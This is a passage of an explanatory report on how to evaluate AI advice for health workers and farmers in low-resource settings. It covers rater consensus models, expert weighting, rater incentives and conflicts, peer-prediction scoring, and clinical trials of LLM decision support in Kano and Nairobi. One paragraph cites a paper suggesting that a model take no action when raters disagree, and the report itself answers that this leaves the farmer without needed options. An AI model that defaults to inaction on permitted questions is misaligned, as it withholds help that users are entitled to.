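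However, competence in this sense means knowing what the group believes, and the group may be wrong. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 234 yes/no questions about bleeding after childbirth. The answers of 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants easily passed the three-to-one test. Of these respondents, 82% said malevolent spirits cause excessive bleeding, but none of the 14 skilled birth attendants, such as doctors, nurses and midwives, did. Nearly all the skilled attendants said firm massage of the lower abdomen treats a womb that fails to contract, but only about a quarter of the traditional attendants agreed.

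An evaluator who used the shared answer as the ground truth would have penalised a model for correct advice about a major cause of maternal death. The survey does help evaluators judge whether a family will act on good advice. Most respondents said that a family who blamed spirits should go to a traditional healer, so a model that only describes the medical treatment may not get the woman to a clinic.

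### Weighting experts by known answers

*Cooke's classical model* measures experts' reliability without relying on agreement among them. Experts first answer calibration questions. The analyst knows the answers, but the experts don't. For each question, they usually give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over ten questions, about nine of an expert's ranges should contain the true value. If only four do, the expert is overconfident.

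The model gives each expert one score for this statistical accuracy and another for informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off can be given zero weight. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, explain that accuracy dominates the result by design, so that experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

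Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, used the model with 12 experts in Burkina Faso, 11 in Ethiopia and nine in Rwanda. The experts answered ten calibration questions, including one about the number of Ebola cases in the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, and the usual minimum acceptable score is 0.05. No expert reached it, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. The weighted combinations scored 0.4 in Burkina Faso and 0.7 in the other two countries. These scores are encouraging, but the researchers used the same ten questions to set the weights and to test the combinations, which favours the combinations.

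Giving every expert the same weight may work nearly as well as weighting them by performance. Aspinall and colleagues analysed a World Health Organization project with 72 experts on overlapping panels. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights on 69% of 112 panels, though the scores came from the same questions used to set the weights. The equally weighted estimates were accurate enough, but their ranges were much less informative.

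To use the model for farming advice in Bihar, an evaluator might ask experts for last year's rice yield at the nearest research station, or the share of local soil samples that lack zinc. Jiang and colleagues warn that such questions are hard to write in fields where few quantities are known, and underrepresented settings often have little published data. An agronomist who knows the yield figures may still be a poor judge of what a farmer can afford. Weighting experts equally is safer when there are no good calibration questions.

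### The case for several accepted answers

When a question has more than one good answer, a method that looks for a single one will treat legitimate differences as mistakes. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that Dawid and Skene's model is designed to "explain away inconsistencies of individual annotators". If most raters work on the wet slopes of Mount Kenya, the model may count a lowland extension worker's different choice of bean variety as an error.

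One alternative is to list all the accepted answers, as Digital Green does with organic and chemical treatments. Another is to keep the whole distribution of judgements. If six of ten extension workers recommend the chemical treatment and four the organic one, the standard is recorded as 60% chemical and 40% organic. A model that presents one treatment as the only option loses marks, even if it picks the more popular one.

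A version of cultural consensus theory can also find several shared sets of answers in one panel. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a model of this kind. With enough raters, such a model might separate highland from lowland practice without the evaluator knowing about the split beforehand.

The evaluator can also report results separately for questions on which raters agreed and those on which they didn't. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with five raters and found that models matched people well when the raters were unanimous. The paper suggests that when opinions are divided, a model may do best to take no action. Inaction is less helpful to a farmer with pests in her field, who needs to know her options and what the choice depends on.

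However, a distribution of judgements also preserves mistakes. If three of ten raters recommend twice the safe dose of a drug, their share doesn't make it a reasonable alternative. A nurse has to give a child one dose. Contraindications, which are reasons not to give a treatment to a certain patient, also need a clear answer. Digital Green's reviewers seldom disagreed about doses, which suggests that experts usually think these questions have one answer, or at least a narrow acceptable range.

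Both arguments are right about different kinds of question. An evaluator can tell them apart by taking each serious disagreement through three steps:

1. Ask each rater what would have to be different about the patient, field or clinic for them to give the other answer. If they name the same missing fact, add it and make two questions, each with its own answer.
2. If that doesn't settle it, ask each rater whether the other answer could cause serious harm in this case. If both say no, accept both answers.
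3. If either says yes, that rater has to name the harm. Someone outside the panel then checks the claim against the current guideline, product label or trial evidence. If the claim holds, reject the harmful answer. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, report the question separately as unresolved.

The disagreement about the feverish child may be settled at the first step, if the raters assumed different distances to the hospital. The choice between organic and chemical treatment would usually be settled at the second. A dispute over whether to put 12 or 24 kg of urea on the Bihar farmer's field at once would go to the third. That step has no vote, so the lone pharmacist who knows that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy can still block the answer.

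These steps begin only when raters disagree, so they can't catch a mistake that the whole panel shares. For doses and contraindications, the evaluator should also send a random sample of unanimous verdicts for the same outside check.

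## Pay, pressure and conflicts of interest among raters

The person who arranges the grading is often also the rater's employer, superior or funder, which can change the scores even if raters don't mean to mislead anyone. Few evaluations of AI advice have measured this effect, so some of the best evidence comes from experiments on phones and small businesses.

### Payment by the piece

In the Rwandan study, Rutunda and colleagues paid almost everyone by the item:

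| Task | Pay per item |
|---|---|
| Senior doctor grades the answers to a question | US$9.17 |
| General practitioner answers a question | US$5.43 |
| Senior nurse answers a question | US$3.80 |
| Linguist checks a vignette | US$1.13 |
| Nurse screens and sorts a vignette | US$0.48 |
| Community health worker records a vignette | Nothing, apart from travel costs for training and a smartphone |

The six screening nurses were paid per recording, so those who worked faster earned more per hour. They got through 7,143 recordings in three weeks, or about 80 each per working day. A nurse who spent six minutes on each earned $4.80 an hour, and one who spent three minutes earned $9.60. The fee was the same whether they accepted or rejected a recording, but they also had to sort the accepted ones by health topic, so rejecting a doubtful recording was probably quicker. Nobody knows whether this affected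 their decisions, because they did not have to give reasons.

The clinicians who answered the questions earned the same for two lines as for a full page, so the fee, rather than a lack of knowledge, may partly explain the brevity that the panel marked down. The linguists also earned the same whether they approved a translation or rewrote it, which may be another reason they left so many of GPT-4o's drafts unedited, despite their supervisors' spot checks.

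The doctors' $9.17 seems to have covered all six answers to a question. With eleven criteria, that makes 66 scores at about 14 cents each. The quickest way to finish is to give each answer the same score on every criterion, which would look like a halo effect. Giving mostly 4s also helps a rater avoid unpaid meetings about scores that differ by more than one point, because a colleague who gives 3s, 4s and 5s will seldom differ by that much. Researchers could check the published ratings for how often a doctor gave an answer the same score on all eleven criteria.

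For Samiksha, the Indian evaluation, Hamna and colleagues paid data workers 10 rupees for each query they wrote or translated and 20 rupees for each evaluation of a response. The workers also had to record a spoken explanation of each rating, so clicking at random would have saved them little time.

Money is not the only incentive. The Rwandan community health workers received no fee but sent in an average of 71 recordings each, against a target of 60.

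Paid raters can also save time by asking a chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one crowdsourcing platform used language models for a summarising task. If raters do this, the evaluation partly measures how much one model's answers resemble another's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* gives an idea of how much this could inflate scores. It scored models against labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions and labels from people who had not. For some labels, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher when people had seen the suggestions.

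### When reporting an error takes extra work

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health extension workers in Kano, Nigeria, who revised their care plans after feedback from a language model. After each patient, the workers said whether the model had made an error, and if they said yes, they had to explain it in writing. They reported errors in 0.5% of 642 encounters (about three). In an exit survey, 10 of 18 workers (56%) agreed that the model sometimes made errors.

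These percentages can't be compared directly, because one is a share of encounters and the other a share of people. A worker who noticed a single error in 30 patients would agree in the final survey that the model made errors, but would have reported only one. Still, the three reports came from at most three people, so at least seven of the ten workers who said the model made errors had apparently never reported one.

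Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the required explanation may be the reason. That is plausible for a health worker with patients waiting, but some workers may have recognised an error only later, or may have meant that any such model makes mistakes. Workers may also have been reluctant to criticise, since one of the researchers works for the company that runs the clinics.

The remedy is to make praise and criticism take the same effort. Samiksha's workers had to explain every rating, favourable or not. In a busy clinic, letting workers flag an error with one tap and having a researcher phone them about it that evening would be more practical. The researcher should also phone about some encounters that nobody flagged.

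### Courtesy towards the sponsor

People tend to be polite about a product when its maker asks for their opinion. For *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, some university students and some auto rickshaw drivers. In one experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and said one of them used "my new player". Participants were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other one. When a foreign interviewer spoke to the rickshaw drivers through a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone, and they still preferred it when its video was obviously worse. Whether the interviewer was Indian or foreign made no significant difference among the students.

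The result may apply less to senior doctors who spend a week grading medical answers, because that task is very different from a two-minute chat about a video and a senior doctor has more standing with a researcher than a rickshaw driver does. It is most worrying for evaluations in which a foreign charity asks farmers or briefly trained health workers about its own chatbot, as most satisfaction surveys of such services do.

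The evaluator can reduce the problem by not telling raters which system the sponsor built and by having someone from outside the project run the sessions. Dell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Indian students gave more feedback on a website to an Indian interviewer than to an American one. They also cite a study of Indonesian health centres in which patients withheld criticism from the government workers who surveyed them. Its researchers proposed asking about events instead of opinions. "What did you do after you got the reply?" is less likely to draw a merely polite answer than "Was the reply helpful?"

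Training also helps. Samiksha's data workers became much more willing to criticise the chatbots once they understood that they were the evaluators and were not being evaluated themselves.

### Rank, jobs and official guidelines

In Rwanda, the clinical director of Butaro District Hospital recruited both the six doctors who graded the answers and the general practitioners who wrote some of them. The head of the national community health programme recommended the community health workers. Both men co-wrote the paper. This was probably the practical way to find willing people quickly, but it is hard to refuse a superior's request or tell him that his project has gone badly.

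Such pressure could push the scores in either direction. A doctor might favor the models to please a director who hopes they will do well, or might score colleagues from the same network generously. The doctors gave the clinicians clearly lower scores than the models, so loyalty to colleagues did not hide the gap. However, wanting the project to succeed may have raised the models' scores, and the data can't rule this out.

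Rank can also matter inside the panel, where each grading group had a supervisor. Dell and colleagues cite research on group decisions in which people of higher status changed their opinions less often than others. If that happened in Rwanda, some of the agreement after discussion came from raters deferring to someone of higher status.

Clinicians may also mark a model down because they fear losing work if it does well. The Kano study offers some evidence against this. Its physicians compared unlabelled care plans from before and after the model's feedback, and later guessed which was which. They tended to rate a plan higher when they believed the model had helped with it, though they may have assumed that the model had helped with whichever plan they thought better. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the estimated effect of the model's help. But less qualified health workers had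 written the plans, so the physicians' own jobs were not obviously at risk. A general practitioner asked to grade a cheap replacement for her own phone advice may react differently.

A rater who works for the health ministry has another reason for caution, because her employer may see that she approved an answer that departs from the national guideline. She may mark down a sensible substitute for a drug that is out of stock, even if she would use it herself. Extension workers who pass on official planting dates are in a similar position. The Rwandan rubric had separate criteria for agreement with established guidelines and for local context, so a rater could at least record that an answer departs from the guideline but suits the clinic. An evaluator could also promise not to share individual scores with the employer.

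### Raters with something to sell

Farmers often get advice from the shop that sells them seed and pesticide. Dealers are appealing as raters because they know what is in stock and what it costs, but they have a conflict of interest. They gain business when a reply recommends a fungicide instead of telling the farmer to pull up the diseased plants.

Even a small incentive can distort people's reports. In an experiment in Amravati, India, described in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked 1,345 owners of tiny businesses, mostly in groups of five neighbours, to rank one another on matters such as profits and household assets. They told half of the participants that the rankings were only for research, and the rest that the person their group ranked highest would get extra tickets in a lottery for a US$100 grant. With the grant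 at stake, the rankings' correlation with the facts was 30% to 34% lower, and people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

A dealer's interest in a sale is at least as direct as an interest in a few lottery tickets. But dealers depend on customers coming back next season, which gives them a reason not to recommend useless products. Ranking neighbours is also a different task from judging advice about crops, so the 30% figure can't be used to estimate a dealer's bias.

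An evaluator could measure that bias with pairs of equally sound replies, only one of which requires the farmer to buy something. If dealers prefer the reply that requires a purchase much more often than agronomists without a shop do, the dealers should not grade choices of treatment. They can still say whether a product is available nearby and at what price. Extension workers and agronomists may have similar ties if a seed or chemical company pays them, so the evaluator should ask every rater about income from sales.

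### Checks and their limits

*Control questions* are items with known answers that the evaluator hides among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that pays a basic wage plus a bonus for doing well on these questions. They conclude that the questions must have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary items. In their experiments, such questions revealed careless work better than the usual method of telling people to tick a particular box.

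A reply recommending 120 kg of urea to the rice farmer in Bihar with half an acre would make a good control question, because every agronomist should reject it. Catching a careless rater takes quite a few such questions. Someone who answers a fifth of yes/no items at random will get about a tenth of all items wrong, and has a 35% chance of getting ten control questions all right.

A bonus for correct answers requires questions whose answers are certain, which excludes much of what local experts are there to judge, such as whether a family will travel at night or whether a farmer can get credit. If the evaluator marks the textbook answer as correct on such matters, raters lose the bonus for using local knowledge. A dealer can also answer every question about doses correctly and still favour the products he sells when rating advice.

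Repeated items have the same weakness. They expose raters who are tired or guessing, but they miss consistent bias because a rater who has it gives the same biased score both times.

Blinding removes raters' motive to favour a source, as long as they can't tell which source they are rating. The physicians in Kano could tell which plan was made with the model's help somewhat more often than chance. Evaluators should therefore check whether raters' guesses about the source are related to their scores.

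Recruiting raters through a body with no authority over them, such as a professional association, makes it easier for them to refuse or be frank. Drawing names at random from a staff register would also avoid choosing people for their known enthusiasm. But ministries and hospitals usually have to release their staff for the work, so recruiters can't bypass them entirely.

Paying raters for their time removes the incentive to rush but can encourage them to work slowly. A reasonable compromise is a fixed fee for a half-day session with a set number of answers, few enough for a careful rater to finish. The fee should also cover meetings about disagreements. Paying community health workers this way would make them less dependent on the goodwill of whoever recommended them.

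### Paying for honest answers

When there is no answer key, an evaluator can pay raters according to how their answers relate to those of others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method, called *peer prediction*, in 2005, with rewards that depend on how well one person's report predicts another's. Simply paying raters for agreement would be a bad version of this, because a rater who knows something unusual would earn more by withholding it.

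The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, deals with this problem by asking two questions: what the rater thinks, and what share of the other raters will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share who gave the answer ÷ predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the actual share × ln(rater's own predicted share ÷ actual share). This sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

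Suppose 100 extension workers say whether farmers should sow beans in February or March. The raters expected 15% to choose February, but 30% do. Everyone who chose February gets an information score of ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = ln 2, or 0.69. If one of them had predicted 20% for February, her prediction score is 0.3 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or about −0.03, so her total is 0.66. The raters expected 85% to choose March, but only 70% did, so those who chose March get an information score of ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or −0.19.

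*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) explains that honest answers earn more because people tend to overestimate how many others share their view. Someone who favours February will expect more February answers than the group as a whole does, so she will expect others to underestimate how many people choose it.

This can protect local minority knowledge. The February group would lose a vote by 70 to 30 but gets the better score. But the formula rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, whether or not they are true. If 30% of raters had learned the same outdated dose and the others didn't know how common it was, the 30% would also score 0.69. Knowledge that very few raters have scores badly. If one rater in 100 knows that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and the raters expected two to say so, she gets ln 0.5, or −0.69.

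The reward also shrinks if everyone already knows how opinions are divided, or if people give the same answer for different reasons. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) attributes both warnings to Prelec. The method would therefore be poorly suited to an old and well-known dispute between highland and lowland extension workers.

With small panels, the Bayesian Truth Serum can reward raters for lying. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, work through a case with three people. Applied to advice, suppose a rater thinks an answer is safe and believes there is a 76% chance that another rater agrees. Her expected total score is −0.45 if she says "safe" and 0.30 if she lies and says "harmful".

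The reason is that Prelec's formula for small groups compares the rater with one colleague at a time and leaves both of them out of the "actual share", so with three raters the share depends on one person. The formula also smooths the share to avoid zeros, so it can only be one third or two thirds. Even if the remaining person says "safe", the share of two thirds is below the 76% that the rater predicts, and "safe" looks surprisingly rare. "Harmful" gets one third, above the predicted 24%, and looks surprisingly common. With the same beliefs and a very large group, honesty would earn 0.19 and the lie −0.24. The Kenyan and Rwandan studies had only two independent scores per answer.

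Witkowski and Parkes therefore designed a robust version that works with three or more people, though only for yes/no questions. It has four steps:

1. Take a colleague's prediction of the share who will say yes.
2. Raise it if the rater says yes and lower it if she says no. The size of the change is the prediction itself or 1 minus the prediction, whichever is smaller.
3. Compare the result, p, with a third person's answer. The rater earns 2p − p² if that person says yes and 1 − p² if that person says no.
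4. Score the rater's own prediction by the same rule and add it.

If the colleague predicted 34% and the rater says yes, p becomes 68%. If the third person also says yes, the rater scores about 0.90 for her answer. In the three-person case above, the expected score is 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a lie, before adding the score for her prediction.

The proof assumes that all raters start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have observed. A panel that mixes village nurses with city specialists, or highland with lowland extension workers, will often break that assumption. The extra question also adds work, since a Rwandan doctor with 66 scores to give for each question would have had to make 66 predictions as well.

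The robust version has nevertheless worked reasonably well in the field. In Amravati, Hussam and colleagues used it to pay some groups, telling them that truthful people would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. The payments made people's reports about their neighbours more accurate and reduced the favouring of family and friends, but did little to improve people's reports about themselves. The researchers did not explain the formula, so the result partly reflects trust in the researchers, and people who learned it might behave differently. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) had earlier tested the method with Indian farmers. It produced reports about as accurate as those from a scheme that paid farmers after checking the facts.

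Raters can still defeat such schemes together. If everyone calls every answer safe, they all predict one another perfectly, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative answers of this kind can pay at least as well as honest ones. Raters who secretly ask the same chatbot will also agree. Zhang and colleagues propose a correction in which the evaluator asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within a group:

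score = agreement with a colleague on the same question − agreement across different questions

Suppose a careful rater and a careful colleague each accept 80% of the answers that the chatbot calls safe. They would match 68% of the time across unrelated answers, so if they agree on 90% of the individual answers, the score is 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. A rater who copies the chatbot accepts all of these answers. She matches the colleague 80% of the time whether they judge the same answer or different ones, so she scores zero. The method works well for detecting raters who copy out of laziness, but someone who first forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer is much harder to catch.

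For a panel of six doctors, making praise and criticism take equal effort, collecting first scores privately and including a few good control questions are more useful than any of these formulas. Peer prediction is better suited to yes/no surveys of dozens of extension or health workers.

### Who gains from the data

The questions and scores remain valuable after the evaluation ends. A company could use the Rwandan questions and answers to train a medical model, and the corrected transcripts to improve Kinyarwanda speech software. Like Rwanda's community health workers, the Indian civil-society organisations that advised on Samiksha were unpaid. Hamna and colleagues plan to find a way to pay the organisations as the project grows.

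Rutunda and colleagues gave the full Rwandan dataset to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which carries out the health ministry's programmes. Researchers can apply to use it, and stakeholders decide each request by whether it offers a "fair value exchange". This rule is meant to let the people who produced the information benefit from its use, and it follows the CARE principles, guidelines for data about Indigenous peoples.

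This gives Rwanda some bargaining power. For example, a developer might have to offer the country's health workers free use of any model trained on the data. The published account does not set a price or specify how much of the benefit should reach the workers. The Centre also runs the community health programme whose head helped choose the workers, so their interests may differ from their employer's. The rule does not cover the 524 questions in the evaluation, which are already online with their answers and scores.

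## Checking expert judgements against laboratory tests and outcomes

Raters who are honest, independent and unanimous can still be wrong about a patient or a farmer's field. To find out how often, an evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as a blood test, a patient's recovery or a harvest.

### What clinicians know and what they do

Researchers study clinicians' everyday work by sending them *standardised patients*, people trained to act out an illness without revealing that they are actors. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes a follow-up in which a survey team visits the same clinician and one member openly plays a patient with the same condition. The clinician says what they would do, and the difference between this and what they did for the actor is called the *know-do gap*.

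In the best-known version, the patient has had a cough and fever for two or three weeks, which should make a clinician suspect tuberculosis. Ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referring the patient, counts as correct. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors handled 81% of the hypothetical cases correctly, 45 percentage points more than when actors presented the same symptoms. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that clinicians in Delhi chose an X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the hypothetical case than with the actors. They also gave the actors more unnecessary drugs than they had said they would.

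Most of these doctors knew what to do, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, a study in three sub-Saharan countries, notes that in-service training has had limited effects. It suggests looking at management, incentives, and how clearly patients describe their symptoms.

A clinician's written answer is likely to be better than the same clinician's routine care, which is fairly good news for an evaluator who wants reference answers. The vignette comparisons in Rwanda and Kenya may therefore have overstated the quality of the clinicians' routine care, even though the models outscored them. The gap between knowledge and practice also limits what good advice can achieve. A model that tells a doctor to order a sputum test adds little if the doctor already knows to order one but doesn't.

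### Four checks on the same care plans in Kano

The Kano study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers rarely reported the model's errors, applied several standards of correctness to the same patients. It covered 660 visits to two private clinics between January and May 2025. Each visit had five steps:

1. A community health extension worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
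2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it or left it alone.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. The model's advice never affected anyone's care.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
5. That evening or the next day, the physician read the test results and graded the worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

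The workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians graded each plan partly by how much healthy life the patient would lose under it, compared with the physician's own plan. The unit was the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), equal to one year of perfect health. Few doctors can estimate such a figure directly, so the researchers gave them a scale marked with familiar mistakes:

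| Mistake | Healthy time lost |
|---|---|
| Giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic | 5 hours |
| Not giving a gout patient drugs that lower uric acid | 8 days |
| Not treating a child's uncomplicated malaria | 11 weeks |
| Not giving a child in septic shock the right antibiotic | 28 years |

The physician chose the interval between two marks and then moved a slider within it. The marks come from published research. For the antibiotic, a 23% chance of diarrhoea, an average duration of four days, and a loss of about 24% in quality of life from the diarrhoea and the medicine multiply to an expected loss of 0.22 days, or about five hours. For septic shock, the wrong antibiotic raises the risk of death from 12% to about 62%. A Nigerian five-year-old can expect 57 more healthy years, so the added risk amounts to an expected loss of about 28 healthy years.

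The scale lets an evaluator treat a dangerous error as far worse than a trivial one, but a few extreme cases then dominate the average. The unassisted plans led to an average loss of 1,018 hours of healthy life, or about six weeks. The average loss was 147 hours lower with the model's feedback, but the standard error was 353 hours, so the true effect could easily have been zero or harmful. The researchers therefore relied more on simpler measures, such as which of the two plans did less harm.

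### What the physicians and the tests showed

The researchers used only the physicians' ratings from after late February, which covered 450 patients, because until then a software fault had put the unassisted plan first for every patient. The physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans. Feedback lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, plus or minus about three. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but useless tests became more common.

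The workers' plans also remained about as different from the physicians' own plans as before. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Similarity to the physician's plan is a crude measure, however, because the physician may have been wrong and a missing vitamin counts as much as a missing antibiotic.

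The laboratory tests make it possible to check the physicians too. This table shows how many of the patients who tested positive would have had a test under each plan, with the total number of tests ordered in brackets:

| Condition | Positive patients | Worker alone | Worker with model | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 (364) | 12 (334) | 9 (147) |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 (31) | 3 (46) | 3 (15) |
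| Anaemia | 49 | 4 (48) | 5 (75) | 4 (22) |

The physicians ordered far fewer tests than the health workers but did not find more of the sick patients. They tested only four of the 49 people with anaemia. This may have been reasonable, because some cases may have been mild, a urine dipstick can give a false positive, and a doctor may treat without testing. Still, an evaluator using the physicians' first plans as the ground truth would have penalised a model for suggesting most of the anaemia tests that would have come back positive. Showing the physicians the results before they graded was therefore a good decision.

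The model's effect on testing was mixed. It led workers to skip 30 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised the worker to confirm malaria with a positive test before treating, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. The model also prompted 27 extra anaemia tests, of which one was positive. Testing the same number of patients at random would have found about three, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for the three conditions hardly changed. The study took place in the dry season, when there is little malaria, so it could not show whether the model would help in the months when malaria is most common.

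### Why academic reviewers saw an improvement

Three academic doctors from Kano, with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the written plans for 59 patients. Two of the three graded each patient's plans, with access to the physician's notes and the test results. The table compares their verdicts with those of the on-site physicians for the same patients.

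| Share of plans | Academics: before feedback | Change (points) | On-site physicians: before feedback | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any error | 63% | −15.8 | 93% | −3.6 |
| With short-term harm | 50% | −12.5 | 91% | −5.0 |
| With a risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8.4 | 47% | −6.5 |
| Less harmful than the other version | 13% | +25.4 | 41% | −7.1 |

None of the on-site physicians' changes is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the two groups disagreed on every measure. Their estimates for errors differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if the estimates are treated as independent. Their estimates for long-term harm are close. They differ most clearly on which plan was less harmful, with a gap of 32 points and a margin of error of about 27.

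The selection of the 59 patients can't explain the split, because both groups graded the same patients. The researchers chose patients whose unassisted plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose rating had changed a lot after feedback. If an unusually harsh rating was partly a mistake, the second plan would tend to look better by comparison, which should have made the physicians' ratings improve more. Because of this selection, the 15.8 points can't be applied to the other patients.

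Missing information is a more plausible cause. A reviewer can only judge what someone wrote down, and a model is good at making a written plan look complete. The physicians had met the patients and could tell, for instance, whether someone was likely to take a daily pill. Abaluck and colleagues tested a related idea by giving the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The model's suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, so poor notes explain only part of its weak performance.

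The academics' extra training may also have helped them see risks that the physicians overlooked. A manual review of the cases suggests that much of the difference between the two groups came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which seldom causes symptoms but raises the risk of stroke over the years. The model prompted workers to treat it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the physicians did.

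The researchers followed the clinics' position and instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority, mentioning it only if there were signs of severe heart disease. But in the published example of its feedback on a patient with a painful joint, the model first raised a blood pressure reading of 163/107. This was a mistake by the clinics' rule but good advice by most guidelines, especially as the prescribed painkiller can raise blood pressure.

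Blood pressure therefore seems to best explain the split, though this is based on reading only a few cases. The two groups probably valued the same advice differently, and none of the three laboratory tests could show which group was right. An evaluator would have to follow the patients for months to see whether they took the tablets and whether their blood pressure fell.

In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority". That conclusion is fair for this tool in these clinics, but it would be unwise to apply it to current models, because models have improved a great deal since early 2025.

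### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a similar tool, AI Consult, where it could affect patients' treatment. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. AI Consult runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer types. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

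*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

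In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was *treatment failure*, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, so even this outcome depended partly on expert opinion.

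Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably changed because patients were unevenly divided between the groups. One clinic, for instance, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

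The family physicians nevertheless rated the AI group's notes higher, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. As in Kano, the clearest improvement was in the written record.

The care may have improved without affecting recovery, because 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. But there is reason to suspect that the notes improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the raters were sometimes grading the model's words. In the earlier study, Penda had coached officers to clear red alerts and told them how they ranked against colleagues, which gave them a reason to write notes that cleared the alerts. In the trial, the tool had no detectable effect on correct antibiotic use in patients with fever or on new diagnoses of high blood pressure (4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5%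 without). But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

The trial also found something like a know-do gap. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases, but it worked from records and could not ask officers for their reasons.

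### Judging the same referral twice

A study in Rwanda evaluates referral decisions by community health workers and by a model against an expert panel's verdict. As a secondary check, the panel judges the referrals again after learning how the patients fared. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for 100 community health workers to record 800 consultations. The model reads each translated transcript, without the worker's decision, and says whether to refer the patient to a health centre. The workers never see its answer (PATH, *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, 2025).

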